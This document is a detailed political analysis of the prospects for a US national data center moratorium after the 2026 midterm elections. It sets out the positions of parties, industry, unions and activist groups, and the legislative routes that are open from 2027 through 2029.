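Under the law, a new Data Center Community Assistance Program will offer local governments technical advice on proposed projects, but the law does not limit noise, heat or water use at data centers. The advice could help a small county with no engineers on staff, which might otherwise have to rely on the developer's estimates of how much water a site will use on a hot day. Many details of the program are still unclear, however, and the advice will help only if state law allows the county to act on it, which West Virginia's does not.

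## How the call was received

The press conference seems to have attracted little news coverage and almost no direct response. States Newsroom published its report on its website, and Iowa's Times Republican ran it the next day. NewsRadio 560 WHYN, in McGovern's home state, ran a short item.

The closest thing to a reply came a day later from Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*, a Washington Examiner newsletter, that he was still firmly opposed to a pause on data centers. They mentioned the growing push for a pause, which could refer to the press conference, Hawley's call the week before or the election.

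Other leading politicians had stated their positions earlier, or were talking about something else:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Brett Guthrie | Against pausing data centers | A speech to an energy association |
| 30 June | Hakeem Jeffries | Had not called for a moratorium | A question from Politico |
| 14 July | Chuck Schumer | Data centers must pay their fair share | An event with union leaders |
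| 13 September | Mike Johnson | Against a moratorium on AI development | A CNN interview |
| By 11 November | Josh Hawley | For a national moratorium | A list of priorities for Senate Republicans |
| 18 November | Brett Guthrie | Still against a pause | Unclear, possibly the press conference |
| 20 November | Donald Trump | For building more data centers | The Senate's vote for BAAJA |

Politicians had little reason to respond to the call. The Moratorium Act was not going to pass in the last weeks of a Republican Congress, and the Senate was two days from passing BAAJA, the permitting law. BAAJA also got much more public attention. *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026), an essay that opposes the law, reports that a video by the actor Mark Ruffalo, also opposing it, had two million likes on Instagram.

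### The White House and Republican leaders

A week before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill in March, the Trump White House published an AI policy framework that urged Congress to speed up permits for data centers and limit state regulation, according to the news site ArcaMax. The administration responded to complaints about electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In July, *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported that Trump was about to announce that 23 governors had signed it.

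Trump still supported building new data centers after Republicans lost the midterms. Symons quotes him warning that without BAAJA, "China will take any Data Center that we don't want". Three days after the House Democrats' press conference, he predicted "tremendous amounts of new building" under the law and said, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers."

Some Republicans think the complaints are exaggerated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in September that "data centers don't use water", which is wrong for any site that cools by evaporation. At a House hearing the same week, August Pfluger of Texas asked witnesses for evidence that people had overstated data centers' water use (Davidson, 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*). Frank Pallone had already objected to a harsher dismissal of opponents in June, calling them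 "real people, with real worries, not paid Chinese actors" in a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

Republican leaders in Congress have given two main reasons for opposing a pause, one of which is competition with China. According to the Fox News report *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), the House Speaker said a halt to AI development would let China get ahead, and suggested that AI companies meet with lawmakers to find "the right balance". His argument would also apply to a halt on data centers. Two former senators, Republican Saxby Chambliss and Democrat Kent Conrad, made a similar argument about data centers in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), urging Congress to avoid "misguided panic" so that the United States could win the AI race.

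The other reason is that Congress could address the power shortage by increasing supply. In May, Guthrie argued for faster permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines, and criticized proposals to limit data centers over their power use (Mackie (2026), in *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*).

### Republicans who want limits

Many House Republicans in competitive districts were less comfortable with Trump's position. After Trump's August post about communities that refuse data centers, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania replied that his communities knew what they wanted to live next to. He said they were "begging us for help" (Davidson and Brugger, *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms*, 2026). These members wanted Congress to pass rules before the election, and Guthrie hoped his Ratepayer Protection Act would satisfy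 both them and Trump. In early September, House Republicans still disagreed about when to vote and what the bill should cover, according to Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026).

A few Republicans went further and asked for a halt. Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, called in August for a one-year moratorium in his state, which the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* (2026) described as a new precedent for the party. Rogers lost. Josh Hawley then became the first Republican senator to support a national moratorium, citing electricity rates (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). According to a repost of Merino's article on VoteWiser, Hawley's list of proposals also included defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and funding rural hospitals. Few Democrats would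 support the whole list, even if they wanted the moratorium.

Opponents don't always believe Republicans who change their minds. When Greg Abbott announced his pause in Texas, Gina Hinojosa said it "could be for one day" and accused him of taking millions from data center executives, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Her campaign website predicted that Abbott would probably lift the pause right after the election. Hawking (2026) reported that he did, in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

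Two prominent conservatives outside Congress have also turned against the industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spends 75% of his time fighting data centers and AI, according to Symons, citing the Wall Street Journal. Kevin Roberts is president of the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Project 2025 policy plan. Symons, citing the Financial Times, reports that Roberts told a post-election summit that Republicans had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers. He said the left "did a brilliant job, politically speaking, of taking that issue from the right".

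Roberts was angry at technology companies for acting as if they could force whatever they liked on Americans. But in the quoted remarks he discusses how his party handled the issue and does not call for a moratorium. Symons wants to warn Democrats that Republicans could use data centers against them in 2028, so he had a reason to choose remarks that make the threat look serious.

Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee and a well-known critic of the data center boom, wants something milder than a moratorium. She told Fox News in September that the country needed "guardrails" for children, workers and national security, and had to make sure China did not win the AI race.

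### Democratic leaders and the case for regulation

Neither Hakeem Jeffries nor Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in Congress, had endorsed a national moratorium before the press conference. Jeffries avoided the question over the summer, while Schumer told union leaders that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to cover their own costs and benefit the places around them, but added that "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

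Food & Water Watch's call for Schumer to step down, written by Gladstone, came the day after the press conference. It concerned his support for BAAJA, not his position on a moratorium.

Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke for members who prefer regulation. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she told Siegel. She sympathized with Pallone, who had told her that local governments in his district kept sending him resolutions against data centers. But she chose to cosponsor the Ratepayer Protection Act with a Republican, Gabe Evans of Colorado.

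Democrats who prefer regulation also disagree about how strict it should be. In July, every Energy and Commerce Committee Democrat who was present supported the Ratepayer Protection Act, and Democrats described it as a good first step. Senate Democrats blocked it in September, and Schumer called it "toothless". Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute told Edwards that Senate Democrats had instead backed tougher bills, including the GRID Savings Act.

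By late July, a month after he endorsed a moratorium, Pallone had moved closer to the regulators' position. He told Siegel that he would first pursue pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed. He compared this with New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul had paused permits first and planned to work out policies during the pause. "We're kind of both saying the same thing," he said.

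Hochul's approach makes new projects wait while officials write the rules, whereas Pallone's lets companies keep building in the meantime, which is a big difference for a developer. Pallone's proposal is also much milder than the Moratorium Act, although the Act's supporters often count him as an ally. The Democratic governors of New Jersey and Virginia have likewise chosen stricter accountability over a statewide halt.

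Some Democrats want a ban only on public land. A dozen in Congress were calling for limits or a ban there, according to a ProPublica report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026). Political Wire published this early on 17 November, hours before the press conference, so the demands were not a response to the press conference. They followed ProPublica's reporting that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who oversees public land and leads the White House's AI push, had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Symons adds that developers had filed 35 applications for data centers on public land.

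The Moratorium Act has support beyond the party's left. The 15 House sponsors LegiScan listed in late August include Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, a leading progressive, and Terri Sewell and Shomari Figures of Alabama, who are usually closer to the party's center.

### Data center developers and AI companies

Industry groups have argued against moratoriums mainly on economic grounds. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition made this argument against state pauses before the November call.

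Business leaders put more effort into BAAJA. Brendan Bechtel, who chairs a regulation committee at the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for more than 250 chief executives, called permitting reform "the single biggest thing" that could help build AI and energy infrastructure. He also runs Bechtel, one of the country's largest construction companies, which stands to get some of the construction work. Symons estimates that the energy and technology industries spent $1 million a day lobbying for a permitting deal.

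The election has given developers a reason to be more conciliatory. John Ashford, who heads the public relations firm Hawthorn Group, told Edwards that the industry faced "a fundamentally new political reality" and needed to work with communities and new lawmakers. Ashford has a commercial interest in giving that advice, but developers had just lost almost all of the local ballot measures.

Before the call, Pallone had his staff spend four months meeting with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and promises to local communities. He told Siegel in July that the meetings were continuing and would help him decide what federal rules to propose.

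AI companies are more divided about slowing AI than about building data centers. Amodei, Altman and some AI company employees have supported slowing AI development, but someone could hold that view and still want more data centers to serve existing customers.

Jason Williamson, who runs the AI startup MythWorx, thought "common sense legislation" was possible after the midterms. He told Newsweek that Republicans needed some wins over the next two years and that this would be one. He was discussing Hawley's campaign, but it is unclear from the quoted remarks whether he wanted a moratorium or milder rules.

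### Unions

Union members have opposing interests. The building trades unions, which represent electricians, ironworkers and other construction workers, have the most to lose from a halt because many of their members would lose work they already have. Unions that represent call center staff or actors have more reason to worry about AI itself.

The AFL-CIO includes both kinds of union. Its support for BAAJA was not a position on the Moratorium Act, since a union could support BAAJA simply because its members build power lines. Schumer made his July remarks at an event with labor leaders about the future of the energy workforce, where many attendees represented people who wanted construction to continue.

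The sponsors of the Moratorium Act have tried to appeal to unions by making union jobs a condition for ending the halt. Construction workers would lose work now in exchange for better jobs later, with no date set for those jobs.

### Environmental and campaign groups

Support for a halt is strongest among campaign groups. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed Food & Water Watch's June letter. So did groups with other priorities, such as Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter regulation of banks and investors. Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, helped launch the Stop Data Centers Coalition the same day, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

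Free Press Action, which campaigns for affordable internet access and independent media, started a separate petition after the midterms and before the press conference. *Tell the Incoming Congress* argues that data centers pollute waterways, raise energy bills and harm underserved communities in particular, and that voters in both red and blue states have rejected them. It calls for a moratorium on new construction and "real guardrails to protect communities". It does not name the Moratorium Act or specify which laws should end the moratorium, so people who want much less than the Act's eight conditions could sign it.

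Environmental groups disagree more about a halt than about the safeguards at issue in BAAJA. The Sierra Club and Earthjustice Action both opposed BAAJA, but a group can want to keep environmental reviews and the right to sue without wanting to stop all construction. Most of the more centrist environmental groups did not sign the first campaign letter in December 2025. The clean energy industry also has reason to be cautious, because data centers buy a lot of new wind and solar power.

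Supporters of a moratorium disagree about its purpose. Pallone and the AI Now Institute see it as a way to get better rules, after which building could resume. One backer of the Stop Data Centers Coalition told Common Dreams that people should consider "not how, but if this industry can operate in a responsible, sustainable manner". Someone who concludes that it can't would see no set of rules as a good reason to end the moratorium.

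## Whether a moratorium could become law from 2027

A national moratorium is very unlikely to become law before January 2029, when Donald Trump's term ends. Trump wants more data centers and can veto any bill that would stop them. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they will fall short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and most of them have not endorsed a halt. Supporters have a better chance with narrower measures, such as keeping data centers off public land.

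Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, with two races still undecided. That is the largest House majority for either party since the 1990 elections, according to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. In the Senate, Democrats and the independents who sit with them gained nine seats and will have 56 of the 100. If every member voted, a moratorium would need these numbers:

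| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House veto override | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column is optimistic, because many Democrats would vote against a halt.

### Starting again in January

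The Moratorium Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, along with every other bill that has not become law. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez can reintroduce it, but it will have new bill numbers and its cosponsors will have to sign on again. They could also change the text, for instance by adding an end date or exempting half-built projects.

Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute told Edwards on 12 November that a similar proposal was likely to return in the new Congress, but that it was "unclear how much steam it will gain".

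LegiScan listed 15 House sponsors of the bill in August. At least two of them, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey and Jesús García of Illinois, had announced in 2025 that they would not run again. If the other 13 all return, and Pingree, Hamawy and Lawrence join them, the bill will have 16 supporters and need 202 more votes to pass the House. Members often vote for bills they have not cosponsored, so the real gap is probably smaller, but still very large.

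### Pallone's committee

The House sent the 2026 bill mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and partly to Foreign Affairs, presumably because the bill would ban exporting AI hardware. A new version would probably go to the same two committees. A committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither. Siegel and Portuondo reported that a moratorium was "not on the table" last summer, when Energy and Commerce was preparing to vote on data center legislation under its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie.

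Frank Pallone is in line to replace Guthrie as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats are already preparing to run the committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). As chair, Pallone could hold hearings on a moratorium, write his own version and put it to a vote.

Pallone may not push for a moratorium soon. On 24 June he said Congress should take "this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). But by 29 July he was telling Siegel he would try "federal guardrails" first, such as pollution rules, and keep the moratorium as a fallback.

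This plan uses the moratorium as a threat, but the threat is weak while Trump is president. Technology companies know he would veto a halt, so they have little reason to accept strict rules to avoid one. They might worry more about 2029, when the next president takes office. A company planning a campus that will take four years to build has to consider what that president might sign, and a House vote for a moratorium would be a warning that a halt could become law.

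Siegel thought in July that aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law even under a divided government, because Democrats might not win the Senate and the Trump administration was enthusiastic about AI. Democrats did win the Senate, but the second reason still holds.

Pallone would also need votes on his own committee, which has 54 seats. If the Democrats' share of those seats matches their 60% of the House, they will have about 32. A bill needs 28 votes if everyone is present, so Pallone could lose only four Democrats without Republican help. Kathy Castor, one of the most senior Democrats on the committee, does not support a moratorium, and neither does Guthrie. Pallone's guardrails would probably pass the committee much more easily, since all the Democrats present voted for the milder Ratepayer Protection Act in July.

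The Foreign Affairs Committee is a smaller obstacle because the speaker sets how long a second committee can keep a bill. The sponsors could also avoid the committee by leaving out the export ban, but they would then have a weaker answer to the objection that a halt would push data centers abroad.

### The Rules Committee and the House floor

Jim McGovern is in line to chair the Rules Committee, which sets the length of debate on a bill and decides which amendments members can offer. The committee can also send the House a bill that other committees have not approved. But McGovern could not force a vote on a moratorium against the wishes of Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, because the speaker chooses the majority party's members of the committee and the full House has to approve the committee's terms for debate. McGovern might be able to get a vote on a data center amendment when the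 House takes up another energy bill.

Jeffries has other priorities for his first 100 days. *Elections Have Consequences* (Beeton, 2026) lists reversing cuts to Medicaid, restoring food aid and extending health insurance subsidies. In an interview, *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES ON MEIDAS TOUCH* (Jeffries, 2026), he also promised to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier for workers to form unions. *The Jeffries Agenda* (Black Power War Room), an unofficial collection of 20 of his commitments, has six headings, from the cost of living to the war in Iran, and none is about data centers or AI. He could include electricity bills in his promise to lower the cost of living, but that would not require a moratorium.

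The Democrats' large majority also gives supporters of a moratorium less leverage. Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. With 260 seats, Democrats could lose 42 votes and still pass a bill without any Republicans, so a group of 16 could not block other bills on their own to force a vote on a moratorium.

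House members can get around the leadership with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill that has been in committee for at least 30 legislative days. A petition needs 218 signatures, as many as the votes needed to pass a bill when every member votes. Members are more reluctant to sign a petition than to vote for a bill, because signing means publicly defying their own leaders. A petition for the Moratorium Act would almost certainly fail, but signatures are public, so Food & Water Watch and its allies could use one to find out which members support a halt enough to sign. The petition would have no effect in the Senate.

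### What the vote on BAAJA suggests

The House has never voted on a moratorium. The closest thing to a test was its 1 December vote on BAAJA, when 46 Democrats voted for the bill and 165 voted against it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

If the 260 Democrats in the new House split in the same proportions as Democrats did on BAAJA, and everyone on the side that opposed BAAJA supported a moratorium, it would get about 203 votes, 15 short of a majority. It would still fall short even if all 11 Republicans who voted against BAAJA returned and supported it.

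The true number is probably much lower, because many Democrats opposed BAAJA for reasons unrelated to data centers, such as its limits on environmental reviews and lawsuits. Jeffries, for example, voted no but never endorsed a moratorium. A yes vote is somewhat better evidence of a member's view of a moratorium, since someone who wants data centers to get power faster is unlikely to want a halt. But some of the 46 who voted yes may have done so because the law makes data centers pay more, and they might support further rules.

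Sponsors of the Moratorium Act also seem to oppose BAAJA. Terri Sewell and Shomari Figures of Alabama and Adelita Grijalva of Arizona all voted against it, according to the *BAAJA House Tracker* from No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign site that opposed the law.

The vote also came from the outgoing House. Dozens of new Democrats will replace Republicans in January, and many campaigned against data centers. Others won in places that usually elect Republicans, and they may be wary of a bill that would put construction workers out of work.

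An earlier vote that day shows how closely members follow their party on procedure. The House agreed to begin debating BAAJA by 213 to 210, with only one Democrat in favor, Jared Golden of Maine (Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026)). At least 45 of the Democrats who later voted for the bill had not voted to debate it. Jeffries could probably win a procedural vote to bring up a moratorium, though he might still lose the final vote. Few Democrats would help to overrule him if he decided not to bring one up.

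### Sixty votes in the Senate

The last Senate version went to the Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, did not support the campaigners' demand in 2025. Even if her committee approved the bill, any senator who opposed it could prolong debate unless 60 senators voted to end it, a step called cloture.

Even if all 56 Democrats and independents in the Senate voted for a moratorium, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60. Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator known to want a national moratorium, and he might not accept a bill with conditions on union jobs and sharing the AI industry's wealth.

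Democrats are also divided. Fifteen of them voted for BAAJA. If the same number opposed a moratorium in the new Senate, only 41 Democrats and Hawley would support it, 18 votes short of the 60 needed.

With 51 votes, senators could change the 60-vote rule by setting a new precedent that lets a simple majority end debate on legislation. Democrats could do this even if five of their members refused. The rule was an issue in the contest for party leader on 1 December, in which Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen, whom Sanders supported, wanted to get rid of the rule but left the timing to his colleagues. Schumer has not committed himself, and he deflected another question about it after winning (Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

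In *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Mesa expects no decision on the rule before the 2028 election, because Trump could veto whatever Democrats passed without it. Some Democrats are also wary of giving up a rule that would protect them when they are next in the minority. Andy Kim of New Jersey called changing it "a double-edged sword".

Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, have a milder proposal, which would shorten the delays after a successful cloture vote and let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. A moratorium bill with Hawley as a sponsor might then pass more easily, depending on how many Republicans a bill needs to count as bipartisan. But the proposal needs 67 votes, and the two senators want the Senate to adopt it before Daines leaves in January.

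### The veto

Trump has given no sign that he would sign a moratorium. When New York paused permits in July, he called it a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere, according to *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (King, 2026). After Congress passed BAAJA, the White House celebrated it as a historic victory for workers and families in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

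Overriding a veto would require the votes of at least 28 House Republicans if Democrats won both undecided races, or 30 if they won neither. It would also require 11 Senate Republicans. These numbers assume that no Democrat voted against the override. If 57 House Democrats did, in line with the BAAJA vote, it would require about 87 House Republicans, roughly half of them.

BAAJA shows that Trump will sign a law that makes data centers pay more for the grid, so stronger protections for ratepayers have some chance in 2027, especially if Hawley and other Republicans support them. Tarnowski expects congressional Democrats to push for more federal mandates because voluntary standards won't satisfy many of them. Pallone's pollution rules would be harder to get past Trump, whose Environmental Protection Agency has been relaxing rules for gas plants that serve data centers.

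### A condition on a spending bill

Congress has to pass 12 regular spending bills every year, and members often attach conditions called riders, which typically forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. Chellie Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the House's bill for the Interior Department, the Forest Service and the Environmental Protection Agency.

She could propose a rider to the Interior bill that would stop the Interior Department from approving data centers on public land. Congress has used such riders before. From 1982 to 2008 it blocked new oil and gas leases off parts of the coast, and since 1994 it has stopped the department from taking new applications to buy public land for mining. Each rider lasted only a year, but Congress kept renewing them.

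A rider is harder to veto than an ordinary bill because the president cannot veto part of a bill. Trump would have to accept the rider or reject the money for several agencies along with it, which could shut down parts of the government. But he was willing to sit through a 43-day shutdown in 2025, and Democrats probably wouldn't start another over data centers on public land. The spending bill would also need at least four Republican votes for cloture in the Senate. The rider is therefore most likely to succeed as a small part of a larger deal.

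Cutting off the Interior Department's budget would stop few projects, because most data centers are on private land and companies that build with their own money don't need that budget. Pingree's subcommittee also doesn't control funding for all federal land. The Energy Department's site at Oak Ridge, for example, comes under a different subcommittee.

Congress can also write a full moratorium into a spending bill. House rules generally prohibit using these bills to change other laws, but McGovern's committee can propose to waive that rule. Jeffries would have to agree, and Trump would have a much stronger reason to reject the whole bill.

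### Budget reconciliation

The reconciliation process lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill with 51 votes. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who is set to chair the Senate Budget Committee, plans to use it for health care and food aid. He expects the bill to be put together in March or April, according to Beeton.

A moratorium probably would not qualify for budget reconciliation. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A moratorium would reduce tax revenue from construction, but its purpose is to stop construction. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, advised against including a $15 minimum wage, even though budget officials expected it to raise the deficit by $54 billion over ten years.

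Democrats might be able to use reconciliation to offer money to states that pause data center construction. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed it. Senators then removed it by 99 votes to 1 for political reasons. But Texas or Virginia could turn down the Democrats' money, so this approach would not amount to a national halt.

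Taxes are the most natural fit. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia told Edwards that Democrats might tax data centers directly or cut their tax incentives. A tax of $100,000 per megawatt per year on the 80 gigawatts that 350.org attributes to US data centers would raise $8 billion a year. A 50-megawatt site would pay $5 million a year, too little to stop many companies from building. A tax high enough to stop them would raise little from new sites, and senators could argue it was really a ban.

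Sanders has a larger proposal that might partly fit the reconciliation process. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public a stake in the biggest AI companies through a federal fund worth about $7 trillion, and pay every American a $1,000 dividend. That would meet much of the Moratorium Act's condition on sharing the industry's wealth. But Trump can veto a reconciliation bill like any other, and Kaine's would reverse cuts from Trump's own 2025 tax law.

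### Hearings and investigations

Investigations are the Democrats' strongest option that does not require Trump's signature. Pallone's staff have already questioned seven technology companies, but as ranking member he cannot force them to answer. If he became chair, he could subpoena documents and require executives to testify.

His committee could ask for the confidential contracts that set what data centers pay for electricity, and for figures on water use at their busiest sites. It could also ask the Environmental Protection Agency how it decided to exempt some gas plants from pollution rules. Bridges expects Democrats to seek more public disclosure, independent impact studies and an end to nondisclosure agreements. BAAJA should also help, because utilities will have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means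 for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

Enforcement could be slow if a company refused to comply with a House subpoena. The House could hold the company in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The House could also sue, which might take years. Large companies usually negotiate instead, because a public fight with Congress is bad for business.

Hearings cannot stop data center projects, but they could give towns and utility commissions better evidence when deciding on them. They would also help Congress find out, before deciding on a moratorium, whether the guardrails Pallone wants would be enough.

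### After the 2028 election

If the new president who takes office in January 2029 supported a moratorium, Congress would need only a simple majority in the House and either 60 votes in the Senate or a simple majority there after a change to the 60-vote rule. Schumer will not decide whether to make that change, because he is not running for re-election in 2028 (PBS News' *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028* (2026)).

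The president might not need to be a Democrat. If Republicans campaign against data centers in 2028, as Symons expects, they might choose a nominee who wants limits. But under a Democratic president, some Democrats might prefer to regulate the industry rather than pause it. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards on 12 November that he would not be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused development while they studied it. But he expected them to look for ways to allow "responsible development".

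Delaying a moratorium until 2029 would give companies time to finish many of today's planned projects, and the Moratorium Act would let all of those keep running. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, a halt that began in January 2029 would leave companies with around 11 times as much compute as one that began in January 2027.
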